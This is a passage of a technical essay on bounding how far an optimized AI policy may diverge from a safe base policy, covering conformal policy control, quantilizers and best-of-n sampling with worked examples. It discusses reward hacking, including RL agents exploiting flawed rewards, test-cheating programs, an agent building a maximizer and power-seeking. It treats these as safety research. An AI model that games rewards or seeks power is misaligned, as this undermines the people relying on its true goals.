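Before the division by ψ, no action has more than β times its safe probability. The division changes this cap to β/ψ, which is usually larger than β because ψ is at most 1. In an example with β = 2, three actions have safe probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and optimized probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Action 3 has a ratio of 4, so clipping cuts its probability from 0.8 to 0.4. The minima are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which sum to ψ = 0.6. After the division, action 3 has probability 0.667, which is 3.33 times its safe probability and exceeds the original cap of 2. The KL divergence from the safe policy is 0.522 nats, and the max-divergence is 1.204 nats.

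| β | ψ | Constrained policy | Largest ratio to safe (β/ψ) | KL from safe (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 4 | 0.838 |

At β = 0.2, the threshold is low enough to clip every action, and dividing by ψ restores the safe policy. At β = 4, it clips nothing and leaves the optimized policy unchanged. A value of β below 1 could never be a cap on the ratio, because the largest ratio between two sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 is always at least 1.

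β/ψ can be much larger than β if the optimized policy concentrates on something rare. Suppose it puts 99.9% of its probability on an action whose safe probability is one in a million, and spreads the rest in the same proportions as the safe policy. With β = 2, ψ is about 0.001 and the action's final probability is 0.2%, nearly 2,000 times its safe probability. The KL divergence from the safe policy is only 0.013 nats. Prinster and colleagues note that bounding the ratio at β also bounds the KL divergence. For the agent's final policy, the corresponding bound is ln(β/ψ).

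The agent can sample from the constrained policy with either of two soft filters. One draws candidates from the safe policy and accepts x with probability min[optimized(x)/(β·safe(x)), 1], which gives a pass rate of ψ/β. The other draws candidates from the optimized policy and accepts x with probability min[1, β·safe(x)/optimized(x)], which gives a pass rate of ψ. In the example with β = 2, the pass rates are 0.3 and 0.6, so the output distribution's density ratio is capped at 1/0.3 = 3.33 relative to the safe policy and 1/0.6 = 1.67 relative to the optimized policy. Both caps are exact because each filter accepts some action with certainty.

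Prinster and colleagues recommend drawing candidates from the safe policy when β is small and from the optimized policy when β is large. Based on the two pass rates, the switch should come at β = 1 if a draw from either policy takes the same amount of compute.

The copyright filter CP-k of Vyas and colleagues is the truncating version of the same idea, and its bound relative to the safe model is 2^k/p. In the three-action example, with a single safe model and a threshold ratio of 2, it would never return action 3. Only 20% of the candidates would pass, so the bound relative to the safe policy would be 2/0.2 = 10, although the true largest ratio would be 1.67.

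### Choosing β from a tolerated level of risk

A person who deploys an agent can usually say what rate of violations they would accept, but has no direct way to turn that rate into a value of β. Conformal Policy Control takes the tolerated risk α as input and picks β from data. Each record contains an action and its loss, a number between 0 and some maximum B that measures how badly the action violated the constraints.

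The losses come from the safe policy or from earlier rounds, so they do not directly measure the risk of a new policy. The procedure therefore weights each record by the probability of its action under the constrained policy divided by its probability under the policies that generated the data. If action 3 is 3.33 times as likely under the new policy, its records count 3.33 times as much. The procedure also adds one imaginary record with the maximum loss B and the largest weight any action could have. It then scales the weights to add up to 1 and computes the weighted average loss.

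The search for β starts at the smallest value on a grid, where the constrained policy equals the safe one, and moves upward. It stops as soon as the weighted average exceeds α and returns the last value that passed. Picking the most aggressive policy with an acceptable estimated risk would instead introduce a bias, because it favours policies whose risk estimates happen to be too low.

In the three-action example, suppose action 3 violates a constraint 30% of the time and the other two never do. The true risk is 6% under the safe policy and 24% under the optimized one. With α = 0.2, the largest acceptable β in the table is 2, where the risk is 0.667 × 0.3 = 20%. The cap also limits the risk to 20%, which is 3.33 times the safe risk of 6%. This agreement depends on which actions cause violations. If all three actions violated the constraint 6% of the time, the risk would be 6% for every β.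 The cap would still allow 20% at β = 2, whereas weighted data would show that changing the policy did not raise the risk.

The main theorem of Prinster and colleagues states that the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how stable the choice of β is. It bounds the expected change in the selected β when one record replaces another, as a fraction of the smaller of the two values. Suppose α = 0.2 and B = 1, and that replacing a record moves the choice from 2 to 1 in 5% of cases and otherwise leaves it alone. Each such move is a relative change of 1, so ε is 0.05 and the guarantee is 0.24.

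The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that losses lie between 0 and B, and that no policy gives zero probability to an action that another can take. Mixing a small share of the safe policy into the optimized one can satisfy the last condition. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy passes the weighted test on the available data, which the user can check before deployment.

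When β changes by some factor, clipping ensures that the constrained probability of any action changes by at most the same factor, and the proof relies on this. For example, raising β from 1 to 2 in the table multiplies the three probabilities by 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33. Doubling β multiplies both the minimum for each action and ψ by factors between 1 and 2, so their quotient changes by a factor between 1/2 and 2. Small errors in β therefore have limited effects on the policy in any environment.

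Some form of stability condition seems hard to avoid. Prinster and colleagues consider a related procedure, in which the parameter changes the loss instead of the policy, and construct three loss functions for which the same cautious search gives an expected loss of 1.5α.

The guarantee accounts for the cap being β/ψ rather than β, because its weights use the constrained policy after division by ψ. But the theorem requires exact weights, which involve a sum over all possible orders of the data and are impractical to compute. The practical version treats the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates both ψ and the largest weight from samples, and the theorem does not cover the resulting errors.

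The method also needs the probability of each action under the policies involved. A model that reasons privately before acting does not provide these probabilities, and Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating density ratios for such models. They also point out that errors in estimated ratios invalidate the guarantees of earlier conformal methods. The guarantee is an average over contexts and data sets, so it gives little information about the risk in any particular context. It also assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same.

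### Results in active learning and sequence design

One experiment used active learning, in which a learner chooses which data points to add to its training set. It covered three data sets, on robot arm motion, the noise of aircraft wing sections and healthcare use. The optimized policy favored records the current model was most uncertain about. The researchers added an artificial constraint that unusual records were likely to violate, so seeking uncertainty led the learner towards violations. With α = 0.2, Conformal Policy Control held the violation rate at the target on all three data sets while the prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without the constraint.

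The sequence-design experiment used Ehrlich functions, synthetic test problems that imitate the search for useful biological molecules. Each candidate was a sequence of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and many sequences were infeasible. The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm. In later rounds, the researchers trained it further on feedback about its own proposals. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control limited this share according to the chosen α, and with α above 0.6 the search did slightly better than without control. Prinster and colleagues attribute this improvement to fewer wasted evaluations.

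A further test compared Conformal Policy Control with a standard form of constrained optimization on a two-dimensional problem. The standard method had a violation rate above 0.4 at all three sampling temperatures, which control how random its choices are. Adding Conformal Policy Control with α = 0.4 kept the rate well below 0.4, with similar or better rewards.

These experiments tolerate violations in 20% of cases or more, and much lower tolerances need far more data. Suppose all the records come from the safe policy and contain no violations at all. Their weights average about 1, and the imaginary record has a weight of up to β/ψ. With B = 1 and n records, the weighted average is then about (β/ψ)/(n + β/ψ), and it falls to α only when n reaches

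(β/ψ)·(1 − α)/α

For a cap of 3.33, this is 14 records at α = 0.2 but about 333,000 at α = 0.00001. The cap itself needs no such data. If we have independent grounds to believe that the safe policy causes some harm at most once in 100,000 actions, the constrained policy with β/ψ = 3.33 causes it at most once in 30,000.

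## Quantilizers and the outputs at the threshold

A quantilizer is a soft filter that accepts the outputs with the highest utility until their base probabilities add up to q. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016) as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a utility function. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only the money, a maximizer has no reason to avoid causing a market crash. A quantilizer could instead start with a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them, and sample from the more profitable ones.

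The base probabilities of the best outputs rarely add up to exactly q. We can lay the outputs end to end on a line of length 1, from worst on the left to best on the right, giving each a length equal to its base probability. On the five-output base, a covers 0 to 0.40, b covers 0.40 to 0.70, c covers 0.70 to 0.90, d covers 0.90 to 0.96 and e covers 0.96 to 1. The quantilizer picks a uniformly random point in the rightmost part of length q and returns the output at that point. For q = 0.20, that part starts at 0.80, in the middle of c, so it includes only half of c's base probability.

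### Three density ratios

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the threshold as the lowest utility M for which the outputs better than M have a total base probability of at most q. Let s be the base probability strictly above the threshold and m the base probability exactly at it. The outputs above the threshold fill s of the available q, and the remaining q − s has to come from the threshold. The share of the threshold's probability that counts is therefore

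λ = (q − s)/m

which lies between 0 and 1. As a soft filter, the quantilizer accepts outputs above the threshold with probability 1, outputs at the threshold with probability λ, and everything else with probability 0. Its pass rate is s + λm = q, so the density ratios are

- 1/q above the threshold
- λ/q at the threshold
- 0 below the threshold

No ratio exceeds 1/q, which Carey proves as a lemma. For the KL divergence, a share s/q of the returned outputs has log ratio ln(1/q), and the other (q − s)/q has log ratio ln(λ/q). The average is

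KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/q) − ((q − s)/q)·ln(1/λ)

where the last term counts as zero if q = s. For the five outputs, this gives:

| q | Largest ratio | Bound ln(1/q) | Max-divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.531 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.263 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.996 | 2.996 | 2.637 |
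| 0.04 | 25 | 3.219 | 3.219 | 3.219 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 3.912 | 3.219 | 3.219 |

At q = 0.10, the cut falls between c and d. The quantilizer is then the hard filter that accepts d and e, so both bounds are exact.

At q = 0.20, the quantilizer returns c, d and e with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Outputs d and e have the full ratio of 5, so the max-divergence still equals its bound. Output c has a ratio of only 2.5 and is returned half the time, so the KL divergence is 0.347 nats below its bound.

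At q = 0.02, half of e's base probability of 0.04 fills the whole quota, so the quantilizer always returns e. Its ratio is therefore 1/0.04 = 25 rather than 50, and both divergences are ln 25, or 3.219 nats, which is below the bound of ln 50. Lowering q from 0.04 to 0.02 raises the bound but doesn't change the output distribution. In general, the largest ratio is the smaller of 1/q and the inverse of the base probability at the highest utility level.

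The KL slack depends on the probability m at the threshold. If t is the share of returned outputs that come from the threshold, the slack is t·ln(m/(qt)), which is at most about 0.37·m/q for any t. If a language model writes long texts that are scored on a fine scale, m might be only a thousandth of q. The slack is then less than 0.0004 nats, so both divergences are practically equal to ln(1/q). This assumes the threshold is known. A quantilizer that estimates it from a finite number of draws has a somewhat different output distribution.

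### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Many utility functions have only a few distinct values. For example, a program might score 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. All passing programs then tie, and a large part of the base distribution can have exactly the threshold utility. In that case, the quantilizer needs a rule for choosing among tied outputs.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that divides the part of q at the threshold among the tied outputs in proportion to P, and contrasts this with the definitions of Taylor and Carey, which require breaking ties arbitrarily. Under the proportional rule, the formulas above still hold if m is the total probability of all the tied outputs.

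Suppose that, on the five-output base, d and e pass a test and a, b and c fail. The passing outputs have total probability m = 0.10, and nothing lies above the threshold, so s = 0. With q = 0.02, λ is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and the ratio λ/q is 0.2/0.02 = 10. Whenever s = 0, this ratio equals 1/m and doesn't depend on q, so even setting q to one in a million makes the passing outputs only ten times as likely as under the base. For any q below 0.10, the quantilizer returns d with probability 0.6 and e with probability 0.4, just as a hard filter on the test would.

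If q is larger than the passing probability, the quantilizer must also return some failing outputs. At q = 0.50, 20% of the returned outputs pass. The density ratio is 2 for passing outputs and 0.89 for failing ones. The max-divergence equals its bound of 0.693 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.044 nats.

A fixed order among tied outputs can undo the benefit of the proportional rule. If e always ranks above d, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 gives e a ratio of 20 and d a ratio of 3.33, where the proportional rule gives both a ratio of 10. The difference matters more when each tied output is rare. Suppose 10% of candidate programs pass the tests, 1 in 100,000 passes by cheating, and q is 0.001. With the proportional rule, cheating programs become ten times as frequent, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose the designer breaks ties by putting shorter programs first, even though the utility function doesn't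 reward shortness. If the cheats are shorter than all the honest programs, the cheats get the full ratio of 1,000 and make up 1 in 100 returned programs.

Ordering the outputs at random for each choice comes closer to the proportional rule but does not always reproduce it. With q = 0.04 and only d and e passing, each of the two orders makes the quantilizer return a single output, so d and e each appear half the time. The ratio of e is then 12.5, instead of the 10 it has under the proportional rule. The designer can reproduce the rule exactly by attaching a fresh random number to each draw, rather than each output, and ranking tied draws by that number.

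### Expected cost rises at most 1/q-fold

A quantilizer is meant for cases where the utility function leaves something out. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that output x does and that the utility function does not count. Since Q(x) is at most P(x)/q for every output,

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q)·Σ P(x)·c(x)

According to MIRI, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. As with events, the bound holds even if nobody has written down the cost function.

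If the expected cost under the base distribution is positive and finite, it rises by the full factor of 1/q only when all the cost lies on outputs whose density ratio is 1/q. At q = 0.20 on the five-output base, the expected cost rises five-fold if only e has a cost, rises 2.5-fold if only c does, and stays the same if every output has the same cost. At q = 0.02, no output has the full ratio, so the expected cost can rise at most 25-fold, not 50-fold.

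The cap and the cost bound are equivalent. If a procedure gave one output a ratio above 1/q, then under a cost function that is nonzero only for that output, the expected cost would rise by a factor of more than 1/q. A designer who wants the cost bound to hold for every cost function must therefore cap the density ratio at 1/q. Under this cap, a procedure maximizes expected utility by giving the best outputs as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. The quantilizer does this, so no other soft filter with pass rate q achieves a higher expected utility.

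Carey turns the cost bound into a guarantee for the true objective. Call the average hidden cost under the base distribution k. If the hidden part of the objective can only do harm, the quantilizer's true expected performance is at least its expected utility minus k/q. Suppose outputs a to e have utilities 1 to 5 and k is 0.05, on the same scale:

| q | Expected utility | Largest possible hidden cost by the formula, k/q | Guaranteed performance |
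|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.05 | 1.99 |
| 0.20 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
| 0.10 | 4.40 | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| 0.04 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.02 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The best guarantee comes at q = 0.10. Below that, lowering q raises the hidden cost that the cap allows by more than it raises utility. The last row understates the guarantee, because the quantilizer behaves the same way at q = 0.02 as at q = 0.04, and its true guarantee at both is 3.75.

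The analysis above covers a single choice. Over a series of choices, the caps on the density ratio multiply together, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which quantilizers behave poorly.

### From actions to outcomes

A quantilizer selects actions, but the harm usually lies in their outcomes. If an action's outcome probabilities don't depend on who chose it, the data processing inequality extends the bound on actions to outcomes, so no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution.

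This bound can be loose because most outcomes can follow from many actions. Suppose e causes an accident 10% of the time and every other output causes one 1% of the time. The accident rate is 1.36% under the base distribution and 2.8% at q = 0.20. That is about twice as high, although the cap would allow a five-fold increase. An outcome reaches the cap only if every action that can lead to it has the full ratio.

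### Hidden benefits

The cost bound requires the cost to be non-negative, and this assumption can fail. An action may have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and the two may nearly cancel in the base distribution. Suppose half of the base distribution has a hidden effect of +100 and the other half a hidden effect of −102. Imitating the base distribution loses 1 point on average. If the utility function ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns only harmful outputs and loses 102 points. The average harm exactly doubles, from 51 to 102, which is within the cap, but the quantilizer also loses all the benefits that had offset the harm.

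Carey's guarantee covers this case if the hidden effect never exceeds some number c. The hidden part of the objective is then at least

−k/q − ((1 − q)/q)·c

With k = 1, c = 100 and q = 0.5, the formula gives −102, so the example is the worst case. The shortfall from c is never negative, so the cost bound applies to it, and the formula follows.

Carey shows that a quantilizer no longer has the best guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but no worse than −c. A maximizer can lose at most c, imitation loses at most k on average, and one of these two guarantees is always at least as good as the quantilizer's. If hidden effects are unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

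Such cancellation may be common. Everyday actions can have large and unpredictable long-run effects, good and bad, and a system that predicts them better than people do could select among them. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The assumption that the hidden part is mostly harm seems more reasonable for a narrow task with a short horizon, such as writing a function that other people will review.

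### Carey's three control tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks where the reward differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and has to reach a finish line, but the agent was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the agent was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true goal was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

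The base distribution came from 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by the given reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. For comparison, one network imitated all the recordings, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the given reward.

On all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agent earned a high reward by exploiting the error in the reward function, but did badly on the true goal. The quantilizers did better than this agent on every task, but somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. Video Pinball was the only task where the hidden part of the goal could only do harm, so the theoretical guarantee applied there but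 not in Hopper.

These results are weak evidence about the cap itself, because the networks only approximate the top fraction of the recordings. A network's errors can make some behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the people who played. Carey names this approximation as one source of error and the limited number of recordings as another. At q = 0.01, the Hopper network had fewer than 40 recordings to imitate.

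### When the base distribution already contains serious harm

The cap limits harm to a multiple of its rate in the base distribution, so it offers little protection if harm is already frequent there. Suppose 1 base output in 1,000 is disastrous and all the disastrous outputs score higher than everything else. The quantilizer then returns a disaster 1% of the time at q = 0.1, 10% of the time at q = 0.01 and every time at q = 0.001. Lowering q to get better results makes disasters more likely, because the utility function scores them above good outputs. If only harmful outputs score well, no value of q fixes the problem, which lies in the utility function.

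Keeping q well above the rate of serious harm in the base distribution limits the risk, but this requires an upper bound on that rate and a task for which the top fraction q of ordinary outputs is good enough. Both conditions limit how much a quantilizer can achieve. If only one attempt in a billion would solve a task, q must be about one in a billion, and serious harm must be far rarer than that in the base distribution.

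*Quantilizers and Generative Models* is more sceptical about quantilizers built on a generative model, which imitates the data it has learned from. It argues that such a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The first claim is too strong as a general rule. The cap allows harm to rise by a factor of 1/q, but it rises that much only if the harm is concentrated in the top-ranked outputs. If harmful outputs are no more common at the top than elsewhere, a quantilizer gains utility without adding risk. The claim does hold when the abilities that make an output useful also make it dangerous, and the 1/q factor then describes the actual increase.

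A variant of the quantilizer samples from all outputs whose utility lies within a fixed margin of the best one. This avoids returning mediocre outputs when good ones are rare, but the cap is not chosen in advance. It is the inverse of the total base probability of the outputs within the margin. With utilities 1 to 5 and a margin of 1, the variant returns d or e and has a cap of 10. If e had a utility of 50, the variant would return only e and the cap would rise to 25. A single rare output with an inflated score could therefore get nearly all the probability. An ordinary quantilizer uses only the ranking of outputs and would give it at most P(x)/q.

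### Building a maximizer

An agent that only has to do well enough might build a second agent that maximizes, since this is an effective way to do well. MIRI replies to this objection that a quantilizer avoids doing so if the action is bizarre under its base distribution. If the base distribution assigns a probability of one in a million to building a maximizer, the cap limits the probability under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to at most one in 10,000. The true figure may be close to this limit, because building a maximizer is likely to rank near the top. The protection therefore comes from the action's rarity under the base distribution, not from the utility function.

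A uniform base distribution does not provide this rarity. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that quantilizers with a uniform base, like maximizers and many other kinds of agent, tend to favour larger sets of outcomes. If a set B of outcomes contains n copies of a set A, then across all the ways to reassign a utility function's values among a finite set of outcomes, the quantilizer favours B over A in at least n times as many cases as it favours A over B. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive keeps more possible futures open than dying does, so all these agents stay alive under most utility functions.

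The theorem is compatible with the cap because a uniform base already gives B more probability than A, and selection can preserve that preference without raising B's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The theorem does show that quantilizing does not by itself protect against seeking options or power. A base distribution that imitates cautious people could provide that protection, because the theorem's assumption of a uniform base would not hold and power-seeking actions might start out rare.

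### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

A quantilizer's max-divergence is at most log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. It can therefore be compared with an optimizer that chooses the best output it can specify in n bits. One objection is that the two are nearly the same, so anyone who doubts the safety of a superhuman optimizer with a narrow output channel should doubt the safety of quantilizers equally.

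Suppose the base distribution favours short descriptions enough that a strategy with an n-bit description has base probability at least 2^(−(n+c)), for some modest constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+c)) then returns only outputs that are at least as good as that strategy. Conversely, in a fixed list of pseudo-random draws from the base distribution, a draw from the top fraction q is likely to appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. An optimizer restricted to short descriptions can do as well as that draw by specifying its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits plus a constant.

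Both halves of the argument compare the utility the two systems achieve, so they do not show that the systems are equally likely to cause harm. An optimizer that picks the best entry from a fixed list returns the same output every time. If this output has a base probability of 10^(−12), its density ratio is 10^12, even if the list has only 1,024 entries and the optimizer uses only 10 bits of optimization. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 gives the same output a probability of at most about 10^(−9).

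The first half also depends on the base distribution giving a reasonable probability to every strategy with a short description, including "type in this short program and run it". Typing a dangerous program may be far rarer in a distribution of ordinary human actions than the program's length suggests. But learning the base distribution from data doesn't assure this for programs nobody has thought of, and as q shrinks, the assurance must cover ever rarer actions. At q = 2^(−40), keeping the probability of running such a program below one in a million requires a base probability below about 10^(−18), unless there is separate evidence that the program would rank below the threshold.

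## Choosing among a fixed number of draws

A filter with a low pass rate can run for a long time before anything passes, and an ideal quantilizer requires the exact threshold for its top fraction. Designers therefore often fix a number of draws n, say 10 or 100, and return one of them. Best-of-n sampling, filters with a limited number of tries, and quantilizers that estimate their threshold from a batch all work this way, so their density ratios are capped at n.

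Block and Polyanskiy prove this for every selection rule, meaning any way of picking one of n independent draws. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the draws and J the position of the one that the rule returns. For any event A,

Q(A) = Σ Pr[X_j in A and J = j] ≤ Σ Pr[X_j in A] = n·P(A)

where j runs from 1 to n. The rule can return something from A only if at least one draw lies in A, and each draw does so with probability P(A). If 1 base output in 100,000 is harmful, a rule with 100 draws returns a harmful one at most once in 1,000 tries, even if it was designed to look for harm.

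If the n draws are independent, the probability that at least one lies in A is 1 − (1 − P(A))^n. This bound on Q(A) is tighter than nP(A) and never exceeds 1. For example, with n = 4 and P(A) = 0.3, it limits Q(A) to 0.76 instead of 1.2.

The bound n·P(A) holds even for dependent draws, as long as each draw on its own follows the base distribution. Proposals that revise earlier proposals usually violate this condition. Suppose the base distribution produces uniformly random strings of 40 bits and the score is the number of ones. A procedure starts with one draw, then flips a random bit 400 times, keeping each change only if the score rises. The final string is all ones with probability above 99.9%. That string's base probability is 2^(−40), so its density ratio is about 10^12, although the procedure scored only 401 strings. A system that shows a language model its earlier attempts and asks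 for a better one can exceed the cap in the same way.

### Best-of-n sampling

Suppose no two outputs have the same score and each has a negligible base probability. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than x. Best-of-n returns x if one of the draws is x and the other n − 1 all score lower, so the density ratio is

Q(x)/P(x) = n·u^(n−1)

as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives. The ratio approaches n for the highest-scoring outputs, so the max-divergence is exactly ln n.

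The KL divergence is smaller. All n draws have a u of at most t with probability t^n, so the value of u^n for the returned output is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The average of its logarithm is −1, and the average of ln u is therefore −1/n. This gives

KL(Q‖P) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 draws, the KL divergence is 1.403 nats, while the bound is ln 10 = 2.303 nats. As n grows, the gap between the two approaches 1 nat but never reaches it.

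A hard filter that accepts the top tenth of outputs has the same cap as best-of-10 and also needs ten draws on average, but its KL divergence is the full 2.303 nats. Which of the two is preferable depends on the measure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compare such procedures by their win rate, the probability that a returned output scores higher than a fresh base draw, with ties counting half. From their formulas we can compute:

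| Procedure | Cap | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.403 | 90.9% |
| Filter with the same cap (top 10%) | 10 | 2.303 | 95.0% |
| Filter with the same KL (top 24.6%) | 4.07 | 1.403 | 87.7% |

Best-of-n wins more often than the filter when both have the same KL divergence, but less often when both have the same cap on the density ratio. The comparison at equal caps is the relevant one for rare harms.

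### When outputs repeat or tie

Many papers have used ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues show that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can return the better output every time, which gives a density ratio of 2, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 for any n. At n = 10 it is 0.685 nats, while the formula gives 1.403 and keeps growing with n.

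In general, they find that best-of-n returns x with probability F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n, where F(x) is the base probability of scoring at most as high as x and F⁻(x) is the base probability of scoring strictly lower. For the five outputs a to e, with base probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, this gives:

| n | ln n | Max-divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.193 | 0.157 |
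| 10 | 2.303 | 2.126 | 1.403 | 1.321 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 3.202 | 3.615 | 3.126 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 3.219 | 5.909 | 3.219 |

Output e has base probability 0.04, so no procedure can raise its probability by more than a factor of 25. Once n is large enough for e to appear in almost every batch, more draws have almost no further effect.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) contains a short proof that ties and repeated outputs can only lower the divergences. We can simulate a score from the base distribution by drawing a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 and looking up the score at that position in the ranking. The best of n scores is then the score at the largest of n such numbers. Looking up the score is a fixed process, so by the data processing inequality the scores diverge no more than the uniform numbers do, and for those the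 formula is exact. The same argument bounds the Rényi divergence of any order α above 1:

D_α(Q‖P) ≤ 1/(α − 1) × ln [n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)]

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* lists the same bound. For n = 10, the bound is 1.661 nats at order 2 and rises towards ln 10 as the order grows.

The KL formula's overestimate depends on how often a batch contains the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the overestimate is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two base draws coincide. If no text has a base probability above one in a billion, it is below 0.00002 nats for n = 100. It becomes large when the best output is likely to appear in the batch. In their example with the language model Gemma 9B IT, the formula is already loose at about 20 draws for prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

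They also prove a tighter bound that uses the base probability of the best output and treats everything below it as if it had no repeated outputs. For the five-output base and n = 100, this bound is 3.141 nats, close to the true KL divergence of 3.126. Since the best output is usually unknown, they suggest using the base probability of the returned output instead, which must still be known, and averaging over many runs. They conjecture that this average never falls below the true KL divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

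Their bound on the gap assumes every output has a different score. With a pass/fail score, the formula can be far off even if no text ever repeats. Suppose 10% of candidates pass a test and best-of-100 breaks ties between draws at random. It almost always returns a passing candidate, so every passing candidate has a density ratio of about 10. The KL divergence is 2.302 nats, while the formula gives 3.615.

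### A filter with a limited number of tries

Now take a hard filter with pass rate p that stops after n draws and returns the last one if none has passed. An accepted output x can come back on any of the n tries, which gives

Q(x) = P(x)·[1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n−1)] = P(x)·(1 − (1 − p)^n)/p

A rejected output comes back only if the first n − 1 draws fail and it is the last draw, so its ratio is (1 − p)^(n−1). For p = 0.01, the results are:

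| n | Ratio of accepted outputs | Ratio of rejected outputs | Returned outputs that passed | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 0.914 | 9.6% | 0.134 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.370 | 63.4% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.00004 | 99.996% | 4.604 |

The largest ratio is always below both n and 1/p. It is close to n when n is much smaller than 1/p, and close to 1/p when n is much larger. At n = 100, both caps equal 100 and are loose. They allow a KL divergence of up to 4.61 nats, but the actual value is only 2.27 because more than a third of the returned outputs are ones the filter rejected.

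Block and Polyanskiy show that if each draw is accepted with probability p, ln(1/δ)/p draws are enough to keep the probability of accepting none below δ. With p = 0.01, 461 draws keep this failure rate below 1%, and 922 keep it below 0.01%.

Returning a rejected output may defeat the purpose of the filter, so many systems return a fixed refusal message instead. If the base distribution never produces exactly that message, its density ratio is infinite, and so are the max-divergence and the KL divergence. If the base distribution produces it once in a million draws, its ratio with p = 0.01 and n = 100 is still about 366,000. Neither number indicates a danger, because the designer wrote the message and knows what it says. More generally, if the fallback returns outputs from some distribution R, then

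Q(A) ≤ min(n, 1/p)·P(A) + (1 − p)^n·R(A)

For a fixed message, R(A) is zero for every event A that excludes the message, so the usual cap applies to all such events.

The factor n in this bound applies to a single request. A user who repeats the request after each refusal effectively removes the limit on tries, so they receive outputs from P conditioned on passing. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this raises the density ratio of accepted outputs from 63.4 to 100.

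### Spreading the choice over several draws

A rule that always picks one particular draw from the batch can reach a ratio of n. A rule that randomizes over several draws has a lower cap. Suppose that, after seeing the batch, the rule returns draw j with probability λ_j, and that no λ_j ever exceeds λ_max. Then

Q(A) ≤ λ_max × (expected number of draws in A) = λ_max·n·P(A)

so the cap is n·λ_max. If λ_j is 1/n for every draw, the cap is 1 and Q equals P.

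Soft best-of-n is a rule of this kind, with probabilities that rise smoothly with the score. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives guarantees on its KL divergence from the quantity

Σ λ_j·ln(n·λ_j)

which is 0 if all draws are equally likely to be chosen and ln n if one of them is certain to be. For four draws with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.106 nats, compared with ln 4 = 1.386.

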